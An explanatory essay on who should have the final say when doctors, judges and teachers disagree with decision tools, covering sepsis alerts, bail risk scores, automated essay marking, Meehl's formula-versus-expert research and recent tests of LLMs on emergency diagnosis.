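# Professional judgement and decision algorithms in medicine, law and education

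## The dispute and its terms

Doctors, judges, lawyers and teachers increasingly work with decision tools. A *decision tool* is any software or formula that turns information about a case into a score, recommendation, draft or decision. *Professional judgement* is a decision that a trained and accountable person reaches by weighing the particulars of a case, without a fixed formula. Professionals, tool makers, employers and regulators dispute who should have the *final say*, meaning the authority to settle the decision, when a professional's judgement differs from a tool's output.

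Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes one such disagreement, which took place a few years ago at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. An ambulance had brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's software flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The protocol required intravenous fluids at once. Adam Hart, a nurse, saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her kidneys could not cope with the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid. This is Hart's account, and the hospital would not comment. The alert may well have been right about sepsis, but Hart objected to the treatment that the protocol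 required for it.

In American bail hearings, which often last about five minutes, many judges receive a *risk score*, a number that estimates how likely an outcome is, in this case rearrest or failure to return to court. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, describes a judge, called Garcia, who departed from the scores in both directions. A 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 gram of crack had a high score, and pretrial staff recommended the strictest release conditions or electronic monitoring. Garcia rejected the advice because the score reflected a long criminal history. In another case, a public defender argued for release because the defendant had a low score. Garcia ordered detention because the defendant had carried a gun with an extended magazine and the tool did not account for weapons.

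The third case comes from Lowell, Massachusetts. In July 2025, an elementary school teacher there noticed that pupils' essays did not match the scores software had given them on the state's MCAS exams. An assistant superintendent reread three essays. Two seemed to be off by one and two points, and the third went from zero to six out of seven. The testing contractor then investigated, and about 1,400 of 750,000 essays turned out to have wrong scores. State officials attributed the errors to a temporary technical fault, as Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The teacher could only report the problem and wait, whereas the judge could overrule the tool and the nurse could do so with a doctor's backing.

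### Four generations of tool and four roles

The oldest tools are *checklists and points scores*, which a person can work out on paper. In the 1970s, psychology professors at Oregon screened applicants for graduate study by adding each applicant's average entrance exam score to 100 times their grade-point average. They told people below a cut-off not to waste their time applying (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993, *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*).

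An analyst chooses the inputs to a *statistical formula*, and a calculation on past cases sets how much each one counts. Dawes and colleagues describe a parole formula with three inputs: the type of offence, the number of convictions, and the number of rules the inmate broke during the last year in prison. Esthappan notes that most risk assessments in bail hearings are of this type, although newer ones use machine learning.

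A *machine-learned classifier* leaves more to the computer. The developer supplies many past cases with their answers, and an algorithm works out which combinations of features go with each answer. Essay-scoring engines fitted to human-marked essays work broadly this way. Texas has used an automated engine for written exam answers since December 2023. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports that officials there stress that it differs from generative AI such as ChatGPT because it does not "learn" from one response to the next. That distinction is weak, since a chatbot's underlying model does not normally change between answers either. A clearer difference is that a scoring engine produces only a score.

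*Large language models* (LLMs) are AI systems, trained on text, that answer questions and write in ordinary language. They have no fixed list of inputs and no single kind of output, so the same model can summarise a medical record, draft a legal brief and mark an essay. Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's records in a chat. Universities are considering LLMs to reduce their markers' workload, though researchers have found that the models tend to give higher marks than people, according to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026).

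A tool's power depends on the role that an employer or a law gives it, not on how modern it is. Oregon's sum, which anyone could do by hand, shut people out of a graduate programme, while ChatEHR only helps a doctor find information.

- **Background adviser.** The professional may use the output or ignore it. ChatEHR has this role.
- **Recommendation that the professional may override.** To *override* a tool is to depart from what it recommends. In Cook County, Illinois, people with the lowest risk scores get a recommendation of release without conditions and people with the highest get one of detention, according to The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray*.
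- **Default that needs a reason to override.** Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in Sacramento, was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong because the algorithm had not allowed for the patient's leukaemia. Hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol after an alert, and Beebe needed a doctor's approval to do otherwise, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* relates.
- **Sole decider.** The output takes effect without anyone reviewing it. In Massachusetts people check 10 percent of the essays that software has scored, so most scores stand unless a school complains.

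All but the last of these can put a *human in the loop*, meaning that a person must review or approve the output before it takes effect. Some laws require this. But a tool's official role can differ from its role in practice. Hart's hospital says AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement, yet the emergency department's protocol had required staff to treat an alert as an order. Time pressure has a similar effect. One judge told Esthappan that on a rushed day, when he had no time to read the file, he would open it and go straight to the number.

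### Why a tool starts a contest over authority

The sociologist Andrew Abbott set out an influential theory of how occupations gain and lose control of work in *The System of Professions* (1988). Most earlier research had studied one profession at a time. Abbott studied them as a system of professions that compete, and called a profession's control over a kind of work its *jurisdiction*. *Muscling in and Making Space*, a study of surgical care for older people, summarises the theory as saying that a profession claims jurisdiction by pointing to specialised knowledge that lets its members classify a problem, reason about it and act on it. In medicine these three acts are diagnosis, inference and treatment.

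Technical change can upset a settled division of work. Abbott's examples include librarians, who faced first microfilm and then computers. A later review of his book, also titled *The system of professions*, recounts how cataloguing, once an esoteric skill, became clerical work after its rules were written down.

Occupations press their claims in the law, in the workplace and before the public, and they seldom win outright. Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues (2011), in *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries*, list the five compromises that Abbott distinguished:

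- one occupation works under the control of another (subordination);
- one keeps control of the knowledge but lets others practise (intellectual jurisdiction);
- the two split the task into parts of equal standing (division of labour);
- one has only a right to interpret or partly modify what the other does (advisory jurisdiction);
- each serves different clients (client differentiation).

Several of these resemble the roles of tools. A risk score that a judge may override is subordinate to the judge. A nurse who must follow an alert is practising on knowledge that someone else controls. The comparison is limited because software is not an occupation, and the companies that sell it and the hospitals, courts and education departments that install it make the claims on its behalf.

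Abbott's theory helps explain why better accuracy does not end the dispute. A profession controls a task because others accept that the task needs its members' knowledge. The better software does part of the task, the weaker the profession's case for controlling it becomes. The resulting contest has reached all three of Abbott's arenas. Hart argued with a colleague at work. Nurses in New York rallied at City Hall against hospitals that they said were paying for AI projects while wards were short of staff. A bill filed in the Texas House would prohibit using AI to score written answers on the state test, according to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*.

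Money matters too. Kroezen and colleagues compared countries that had let nurses prescribe, and found that nurses tended to gain wider prescribing rights where the aim was efficiency. The case for automatic grading in Texas also rests partly on cost. A spokesperson for the state's education agency told Menchaca that scoring by hand would need four to five times as many scorers and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year.

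Professionals sometimes welcome a new tool. In *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy*, Baeza, Hindmarsh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 staff at five English cancer centres about software that outlines healthy organs on scans so that radiation can avoid them. The staff were overwhelmingly positive, and one oncologist said they could no longer do without it. The software took over routine drawing, which freed staff for work they considered more expert, while oncologists remained responsible for approving every outline and the treatment plan. By contrast, radiologists in an earlier study that Baeza and colleagues cite saw diagnostic AI as a challenge to their jurisdiction. Interviews cannot show whether the outlines were accurate, but these suggest that professionals object much less to giving up routine work than to giving up decisions.

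### How to score a decision

Researchers judge whether a person or tool was right by comparing the answer given with a *reference answer*, which they treat as correct. On a yes-or-no question, a *false positive* is a wrong "yes", such as a sepsis alert for a patient without sepsis, and a *false negative* is a wrong "no". *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the person or tool correctly identifies, and *specificity* is the share of non-cases correctly identified as such.

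The table uses invented numbers for a sepsis alert in 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have sepsis.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 90 (false positives) | 170 |
| No alert | 20 (false negatives) | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The tool flags 80 of the 100 patients with sepsis, so its sensitivity is 80 percent. It raises no alert for 810 of the 900 patients without sepsis, so its specificity is 90 percent. More than half of its alerts (90 of 170) are still false, because patients without sepsis far outnumber those with it. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, estimated to Scientific American that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. That is one nurse's impression, but a tool with high sensitivity and specificity could easily produce that rate of false alerts.

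Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, can mislead even more. The alert in the table is correct for 890 of 1,000 patients. A tool that never gave an alert would be correct for 900 but would miss every case of sepsis. The same problem affects predictions of violent crime by people awaiting trial, because few of them commit violent crimes. A critic quoted in The Appeal points out that a tool built purely for accuracy would predict that none of them will.

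Most tools produce a number, and someone has to choose the *threshold* above which it triggers an alert or a recommendation. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms. Someone must decide how bad each kind of error is before any calculation can set the threshold, and the two kinds may harm different people. Judges told Esthappan that they feared the news coverage if someone they released hurt another person. They faced no comparable scrutiny for detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has part of the final say, even if a professional signs every decision.

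### Where reference answers come from

A biopsy is close to an ideal check on a diagnosis. A doctor or a program judges from a scan whether a lump is cancerous, then a laboratory examines the tissue, and the result does not depend on the earlier judgement. A person still has to read the slide, and some readings are better than others. Dawes and colleagues describe a 1972 study in which pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease, then usually fatal, from biopsy slides. Their overall ratings had little relation to how long the patients lived. Survival was a sounder reference answer for severity than expert opinion. Even in medicine, treatment choices are harder to score than diagnoses, because nobody sees how the same patient would have fared on the other drug.

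Bail has a reference answer of a sort, since courts can see whether a released defendant returns and whether he is rearrested. But rearrest depends on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. Nobody can find out whether the man with the extended magazine would have harmed anyone, because Garcia detained him. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*, in which the decision itself determines which outcomes can be observed. Sentencing is harder still to check, because a judge may be trying to punish, deter and protect the public all at once, and no later event reveals what the right number of years was.

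The usual check on an essay's mark is a second reader's mark, which works for gross errors. Hardly anyone would defend the zero in Lowell after a second reader had given the essay six out of seven. The one-point difference on another of the essays is harder to judge, since two experienced teachers could easily differ by as much. An opinion quoted by News-Journal makes the same point about a check on the Texas engine, which could show whether machine and human agreed but not necessarily which was right. Menchaca reports that in spring 2026 Texas received 64,489 requests to rescore written answers on its reading exams, and that human readers raised more than 13,300 scores. Computers had given 58 percent of the scores that were raised and people the other 42 percent, so human readers were often correcting other human readers. Schools chose which tests to send back, so these figures do not give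 an error rate for computers or people.

Agreement between markers also does not make a mark meaningful. Christodoulou and Wheadon, whose company sells AI-assisted marking, separate *reliability* (would the test give the same result again?) from *validity* (does it measure what it should?) in *The black box of AI assessment* (2026). Markers of a ten-word spelling test would agree almost perfectly but learn little about how well a child writes. When a study uses a professional's opinion as the reference answer, a tool can at best match that opinion. The study cannot show that the tool is better than the professional, or rule out that both are making the same mistake.

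### Kinds of evidence

The oldest studies compare the predictions of a formula and an expert given the same information. Most report that the formula predicts better, a claim with its own long literature. Newer tests compare professionals with AI systems, often on *vignettes*, written cases that stand in for real patients, litigants or pupils. These tests can show who comes closer to a reference answer under test conditions, but whoever wrote the vignette has already noticed what matters, such as a catheter below a patient's collarbone.

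Whether a professional with a tool does better than either alone is a separate question, and answering it requires experiments in which people use the tool. These experiments can reveal *automation bias*, which is accepting a tool's output when examining the case oneself would have shown it to be wrong, and *algorithm aversion*, which is giving a tool's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. Researchers can look for *deskilling*, the loss of unaided ability through reliance on a tool, by following people over time. Randomised trials in clinics, courts and classrooms test whether introducing a tool changes what happens to patients, defendants and pupils. These trials give the best evidence of cause and effect, though a result from one hospital or court may not hold in another.

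Records and interviews from systems in daily use show how people behave under heavy workloads, but they rarely isolate what the tool caused. Public disputes reveal failures and grievances that trials miss, but provide little evidence of how common they are. Statutes and court rulings determine who may decide and who is liable for a mistake. Whether the law gives that authority to the right people is partly a moral question, so accuracy figures alone cannot answer it.

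## Why formulas often predict better than experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book comparing two ways to make a forecast from the facts of a case. A psychiatrist or a parole board usually reads the file and forms a view. Meehl called this the clinical method. A clerk could instead put the same facts into an equation, or look them up in a table of past outcomes, and get the same answer every time. Meehl asked which method is more accurate when both use the same data.

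Comparisons between experts and formulas concern how each combines information, regardless of how it was gathered. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, point out that a formula can include both a test score and a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn. They also argue that professionals cannot avoid choosing between the methods by using both. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school must still either admit or reject the applicant.

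Possibly the earliest comparison dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about men paroled in Illinois and counted how many were favourable for each man. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. When two prison psychiatrists predicted that a man would violate parole, one was right 30 percent of the time and the other 51 percent, the same as Burgess's count. The psychiatrists and the count predicted success about equally well, but unlike the count, the psychiatrists left many cases undecided. By 1954 Meehl had collected about 20 such studies, and in every one the statistical method did at least as well as the experts.

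### What 136 studies found

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the standard review, covers 136 studies that compared human predictions about health or behaviour with those of a formula, table or program. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts were substantially better in 6 to 16 percent.

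Grove and Meehl describe how the team chose the studies in an earlier account of the same review. Each study had to be in English, date from the 1920s or later, and report accuracy figures for both methods on the same people. The team left out studies in which experts could skip hard cases. It also required that both sides have the same information, or that one have everything the other had and more. The experts had more information in most of the studies, and the formula never did. A "substantial" difference meant, for example, 60 percent of predictions right against 50. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly level and 8 favoured the experts.

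The formula usually predicted either clearly better than the experts or about as well. Grove and Meehl argue that the formula is preferable even when the two do equally well, because it costs less. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. Experience and training made little difference to how well the experts predicted. Grove and colleagues found that experts did worse relative to the formula when the data included an interview.

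The eight exceptions had no profession or subject in common. Grove and Meehl attribute them to chance and to the experts' extra information. Dawes and colleagues describe two medical studies that fit the second explanation. In one, a critical care specialist predicted patients' outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE-II, but the specialist had also examined the patients and taken their histories. A later version of the system did better than judgements like the specialist's. Because the specialist had extra information, the study doesn't show whether doctors or formulas are better at combining the same data. A hospital choosing between the two may still count the result in the doctor's favour, since examining patients is part of the doctor's job.

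Some formulas that beat the experts still predicted poorly. Dawes and colleagues report a study of Pennsylvania parole decisions that compared interviewers' ratings with what parolees did over the following year. No rating had a correlation above .06 with any outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula with three inputs reached only .22. The researchers could follow only the men the board released, about 85 percent of those it considered, so the study does not show how well either method would have predicted the behaviour of the rest.

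### Consistency, weights and feedback

People often judge the same facts differently on different days. Lewis Goldberg, a psychologist, showed how much this inconsistency reduces accuracy. He asked 29 clinical psychologists to say from personality test scores whether patients were neurotic or psychotic, then built a formula for each psychologist that imitated that person's own judgements. Dawes (1979) reports in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that 26 of the 29 formulas predicted the diagnosis better than the psychologist they imitated. The formulas used no information that the psychologists lacked, but they applied each psychologist's usual policy consistently.

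Experts also find it hard to give each fact its proper weight. Dawes asks readers to compare two applicants for graduate school, one with an exam score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. Few people know how widely each measure varies or how well it predicts success, so they have no sound way to weigh one against the other. The pathologists who misjudged the severity of Hodgkin's disease had similar trouble. A formula that combined the nine separate features they had scored on each slide did predict survival to some extent, which shows that they had noticed useful information but combined it poorly.

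Professionals often lack the feedback they need to correct their errors because they never learn how their cases turned out. What they do learn can mislead them. An admissions officer who sees an admitted student flourish may credit her own judgement when the teaching deserves much of the credit. Grove and Meehl report that even with immediate feedback over 861 trials, Goldberg's judges did not do nearly as well as a simple formula with four inputs. A statistician who learns of an error can change the formula, which then applies the correction every time.

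Dawes then showed that the weights need not be very good. He and his colleague Bernard Corrigan compared judges with several kinds of formula. The crudest put the inputs on a common scale and added them with equal weights. The table gives the correlations Dawes reports between predictions and outcomes for four of the comparisons.

| Outcome | Judges | Formulas imitating the judges | Equal weights | Fitted formula on new cases |
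|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .34 | .46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .60 | .57 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings, Oregon | .19 | .25 | .48 | .38 |

Equal weights predicted better than the judges in every row, and better than the fitted formula, whose weights came from past outcomes, in every row but the first. The amount of data probably explains the exception, because a fitted formula needs roughly 15 to 20 cases for each input before its weights become reliable. The diagnosis study had 861 patients and 11 inputs, but the grade studies had only 90 students and 10 inputs. The .19 for the Oregon admissions committee is the least reliable figure here, because it comes from only 23 students, all of whom the committee had admitted.

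Equal weights do well because changing the weights often changes the ranking very little. If two inputs are unrelated, doubling the weight of one gives a total that correlates .80 with the total from doubling the other. It matters more to choose relevant inputs and to know whether each one raises or lowers the chance of the outcome. In *The surprising power of simple predictions*, Harford (2026) retells an example from Dawes, which subtracts how often a couple argue from how often they have sex. The result was positive for 28 of 30 happy couples and negative for all 12 unhappy ones. Someone still had to think of those two inputs, and Dawes believed that experts are good at that.

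### Recht's proof

Recht, who writes on machine learning, argues that the way Meehl framed the question made the formula almost bound to predict better than the expert. His framing involved a short list of possible outcomes, data that a machine can read, and scoring by average success.

1. Sort the cases into groups whose recorded data are identical. Every case in a group must get the same prediction, *p*, because nothing in the data tells the cases apart.
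2. Choose a penalty, S(*p*, *y*), for predicting *p* when the outcome is *y*. Let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.
3. Let *q* be the share of a group for whom the event happens. The group's average penalty is *q* × S(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) × S(*p*, 0).
4. The overall average is the sum of these group averages, each multiplied by the group's share of all cases. The way to make it as low as possible is to choose the best *p* for each group separately.
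5. That best *p* depends only on *q* and the penalty. If the penalty counts errors, the best prediction is whichever outcome is more common in the group. If it is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, known as the Brier score, the best prediction is *q* itself.
6. Nobody knows *q* for future cases, but past cases give a good estimate if the future resembles the past.

Suppose 100 prisoners have identical files and 70 will stay out of trouble after release. A rule that predicts success for all of them is right 70 times. A parole board might instead predict that 30 will fail, based on a hunch unrelated to the outcome. On average, 49 of its 70 predictions of success and 9 of its 30 predictions of failure would be correct, or 58 in all. To beat the rule, the board needs information that is not in the file.

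Recht calls this *metrical determinism*, meaning that the choice of scoring method determines which procedure is best. The proof shows that the ideal prediction is statistical, but not that any particular product comes close to it. A developer may have too few past cases, poor inputs or a lot of missing data. The proof explains the results of the 136 studies, but it cannot replace a test of the tool that a hospital or court plans to use.

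### Decisions that do not fit the proof

Decisions about bail and sepsis come fairly close to Meehl's conditions, since a defendant either returns to court or does not, and a patient either has sepsis or does not. Much professional work has no such short list of answers, as when a judge writes an opinion, a teacher comments on a draft, or a doctor plans treatment with a patient who has several illnesses. Meehl thought expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions like these. LLMs can now produce such texts too, but the proof is no reason to expect them to do it better or worse than a professional.

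Algorithms need machine-readable data. LLMs can now process the notes in an electronic health record, so this requirement excludes less than it once did, but it still excludes anything that nobody has written down. The gun that worried Judge Garcia would be easier to account for, because developers could add weapons to the tool's inputs.

A prison sentence has no correct answer to compare it with, so we cannot calculate an average success rate for sentencing decisions. Recht adds that doctors and judges often consider benefits that no score records, and that the people affected care more about their own case than about the average. For cases without a measurable outcome, Dawes proposes agreeing on which factors matter and adding them up with equal weights. That would make decisions more consistent, but nobody could check whether they were better.

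Some professionals say that statistics cannot apply to an individual. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that even if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent does not have an 80 percent chance of doing so. In his view, the delinquent is certain to reoffend or certain not to, depending on the course of his life. Grove and Meehl reply that a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette just once would still choose a revolver with one bullet over a revolver with five. They concede that there is a real difficulty because each person belongs to many groups with different rates. A 75-year-old man's chance of dying within a year is higher if he has a damaged heart valve and lower if he walks five miles a day. But a doctor who relies on experience also has to decide which past patients resemble the current one, usually without figures.

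A forecast may also fail to answer the question a judge faces. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), a set of research notes last updated in 2025, endorses the legal scholar Sonja Starr's point that a person's risk of reoffending under present conditions is different from the effect that a longer or shorter sentence would have on that risk. Grove and Meehl correctly say that anyone who chooses an intervention is already predicting its effect. But a score that predicts reoffending does not predict the effect of a sentence, and it is a mistake for a judge to treat it as if it did.

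Formulas also go out of date. Recht notes that medical risk scores may stay the same for decades although they lose their value within years. Dawes and colleagues answer that people can update a formula as new results come in, while clinicians seldom check their old predictions systematically. This defence holds only where someone does update the formula.

### Broken legs and trustworthy intuition

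Meehl foresaw the most obvious objection to following a formula, which is that it can leave out a decisive fact. In his example, a formula gives a professor an 84 percent chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but a researcher then learns that the professor has broken a leg and is in a hip cast. Anyone sensible would ignore the formula. Such facts may each be too rare to include in a formula, but together they could affect many cases.

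Grove and Meehl accept the broken-leg example but not the freedom to override formulas that professionals claim from it. A cast is easy to see, and its effect on a person's movements is well known. A parole board that sets a formula aside because a prisoner seems remorseful can be sure neither of the remorse nor of its effect on his behaviour. Adam Hart's objection in the emergency department came close to meeting the standard of the broken leg, because the catheter was in plain view and doctors know well what too much fluid can do to a patient with failing kidneys. Garcia's reason was weaker because, although the gun was a definite fact, its link to what the defendant would do on release was much less certain.

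A few early experiments let experts adjust a formula's answer. Goldberg gave clinicians a rule for telling neurosis from psychosis that was right about 70 percent of the time, and they did worse than the rule. In another experiment, people tried to name the winners of a baseball award after learning of a rule that was right 70 percent of the time. Those who knew more about baseball did worse than those who knew less, apparently because they used the rule less often. Dawes and colleagues admit that researchers had tested such adjustments in only a few settings.

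Other psychologists have come to admire expert intuition, with good evidence. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together because they expected to disagree. Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters who made good decisions in seconds. They discuss research on nurses in neonatal intensive care who could recognise a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how they did it, so interviewers went through particular cases with them and identified the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

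Kahneman and Klein agreed that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the person has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Confidence is not a reliable guide, because a mistaken intuition can feel just like a sound one. In some settings, people even learn the wrong lesson from experience. An early 20th-century physician accurately predicted which patients were about to develop typhoid, but he was infecting them by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands to check his hunches.

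Some tasks within a profession offer better conditions for learning good judgement than others. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that listed court judges and college admissions officers among the occupations where experienced people performed poorly. Nurses and physicians appeared on both that list and the list of occupations where experienced people performed well. A nurse may see within hours whether an infant is ill, while a bail judge gets no such feedback about the defendants he detains.

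An expert may meet the conditions and still predict less accurately than a formula. Kahneman and Klein note that experienced clinicians may predict better than novices but worse than a simple statistical model. The regularities that an expert learns from can also be used to build a formula, provided that someone records the cues. The expert's advantage is clearest where the cues are reliable but not yet in the data, as with the nurses before the interviews.

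### When an override improves accuracy

Suppose a tool gives the right answer in 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and a professional reverses 100 of its answers. Each reversal either corrects an error or creates one.

| Tool's accuracy in the 100 reversed cases | Errors created | Errors corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 70 | 30 | 760 of 1,000 (76 percent) |
| 50 percent | 50 | 50 | 800 of 1,000 (80 percent) |
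| 30 percent | 30 | 70 | 840 of 1,000 (84 percent) |

If a tool that chooses between two answers has overall accuracy *a*, and a professional reverses a share *r* of its answers, of which a share *t* were right, final accuracy is *a* + *r*(1 − 2*t*). Overrides raise accuracy only if *t* is below one half. This condition doesn't depend on the tool's overall accuracy, so a professional can improve even an excellent tool by finding the few cases where it is usually wrong. That takes skill, because a professional using a tool that errs in 20 percent of all cases has to pick out a set in which it errs more than half the time. Reversing 10 percent of its answers at random would lower accuracy from 80 to 74 percent. With more than two possible answers the task is harder still, because the professional may replace one wrong answer with another.

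Grove and Meehl argue that if clinicians had been right in most of their disagreements with the formula, they would have beaten it overall, and the studies show that they did not. This argument applies only to yes-or-no predictions where the formula won. Where the two were level, as in nearly half of the 136 studies, the clinicians must have been right in about half of the disagreements. Some disagreements reflect a real "broken leg", a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. But Grove and Meehl recognise that many may come only from clinicians weighing the same facts inconsistently, and that the bad overrides could hide the good ones. Grove and Meehl suggest that clinicians should override a formula occasionally, for very clear reasons, though they knew of no study that had tested this advice. Researchers have since examined bail judges' overrides and pooled the results of experiments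 on people working with AI.

The condition changes when one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose missing a case of sepsis is nine times as harmful as a false alarm. A nurse who treats a patient as having sepsis after a "no" from the tool risks a false alarm to avoid a miss. This does more good than harm if the tool is right in fewer than 90 percent of such cases. A nurse who dismisses an alert risks a miss to avoid a false alarm, which does more good than harm only if the tool is right in fewer than 10 percent of such cases. In general, if *M* is the harm of a miss and *F* the harm of a false alarm, reversing a "no" is worthwhile when *t* is below *M* / (*M* + *F*), and reversing a "yes" is worthwhile when *t* is below *F* / (*M* + *F*).

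This can invert the results in the table. If all 100 reversals change "no" to "yes" and the tool was right in 70 of them, accuracy falls to 76 percent. But the nurse has caught 30 cases of sepsis and raised 70 false alarms. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a missed case as nine, total harm falls by 200 units (30 × 9 − 70). If all 100 change "yes" to "no" and the tool was right in 30, accuracy rises to 84 percent. But the nurse has avoided 70 false alarms and missed 30 patients with sepsis, so harm rises by 200 units.

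The early comparisons mostly ignored that some errors are worse than others, and critics objected to this too. Dawes replied that a graduate school with a fixed number of places only needs to rank its applicants well. He added that the critics had never specified a weighting of errors that would make the clinicians do better than the formulas. The first reply does not help with sepsis or bail, where the decision is yes or no for each person. The second is stronger, because once someone has decided how bad each kind of error is, a developer can account for the difference by moving the formula's threshold.

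## Tests that pit experts against AI systems

Unlike the early formulas, an LLM can attempt the same open-ended work as a professional, so researchers can give both the same cases and compare the results. In the tests below, the person and the system answer separately.

Earlier LLMs had no clear advantage over doctors. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* cites a review of 83 studies in which models such as GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis 52.1 percent of the time on average. Non-expert doctors did about as well, and experts did considerably better. Newer models have outperformed doctors in several large tests.

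### Emergency patients in Boston

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1 model, released in December 2024, on the records of 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Two senior hospital doctors specialising in internal medicine read the same records. At each of three stages, the model and the doctors listed up to five possible diagnoses.

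1. At triage, where a nurse decides how urgently a patient needs a doctor, the record held the nurse's notes, the main complaint and the first vital signs.
2. After the emergency doctor's examination, it also held the patient's history, laboratory results, imaging reports and the doctor's reasoning.
3. On admission to a ward or intensive care, it held the admitting team's own findings and plan.

According to Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, an earlier version of the paper, two other senior doctors set the reference answers by reading each patient's whole record, including later visits, and agreeing on a final diagnosis. They then graded the lists from 0 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. A program had put all the lists into one format, which hid their origin well. One grader answered "can't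 tell" for 84 percent of them and the other for 94 percent.

The table gives the share of lists that contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about nine more patients than one physician and 13 more than the other. By admission, its lead over the better physician had shrunk to two patients. The differences were statistically significant only at the first two stages.

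A list could count as correct even if the right diagnosis came fifth, so the 67.1 percent figure doesn't measure how often o1's first choice was right. The graders also had to use some judgement, and they gave the same grade to only 54 percent of the lists before discussing their differences.

A triage nurse had already noted a presumptive diagnosis in the records, which from the second stage also included the treating doctors' reasoning. The two physicians had the same help, so the comparison was fair, but it does not show what o1 could do without a nurse and a doctor to examine the patient first. All the patients were ill enough for the hospital to admit them, so the test cannot show how often o1 would suspect a serious disease in someone who could safely go home.

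Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept because emergency staff often care less about naming the disease than about deciding whom to treat first and whom to admit. Brodeur said in eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* that a model could name the right disease and still recommend unnecessary tests that put the patient at risk.

The team also tested a preview version of o1 on several sets of written cases and compared it with doctors who had answered the same cases in earlier studies. On five vignettes about treatment, the model's median score was 89 percent, against 34 percent for doctors using their usual reference sources. On six diagnostic vignettes it scored 97 percent against 74, but with so few cases the difference was not statistically significant. The model was also not significantly better at listing the diagnoses that a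 doctor must not miss.

The model's largest lead over senior doctors was on a ten-point scale for documenting clinical reasoning. It got full marks on 78 of 80 answers, compared with 28 of 80 for the doctors. LLMs easily produce the complete written explanations that this scale rewards, while busy doctors often do not.

A model may have memorised the answers to published cases. GPT-4 did significantly worse on unpublished vignettes than on published ones, according to *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?*. Brodeur and colleagues checked for memorisation with 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model's list contained the right diagnosis in 79.8 percent of the cases published before its training data ended and 73.5 percent of those published later, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The emergency records are even better evidence because they were private.

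### Cases revealed step by step

A vignette usually gives the reader all the important facts at once, but a doctor with a new patient has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises that test this skill.

1. The doctor or AI system reads a summary of two or three sentences, such as a man's age, his fever and his difficulty breathing.
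2. It then asks questions or orders specific tests. A separate LLM, called the gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals only what the request covers. It refuses vague requests.
3. If the published case does not include a test, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. The reply "not available" would have hinted that the test was a dead end.
4. The doctor or system commits to one diagnosis, and a third LLM compares it with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of four or five counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be much the same.

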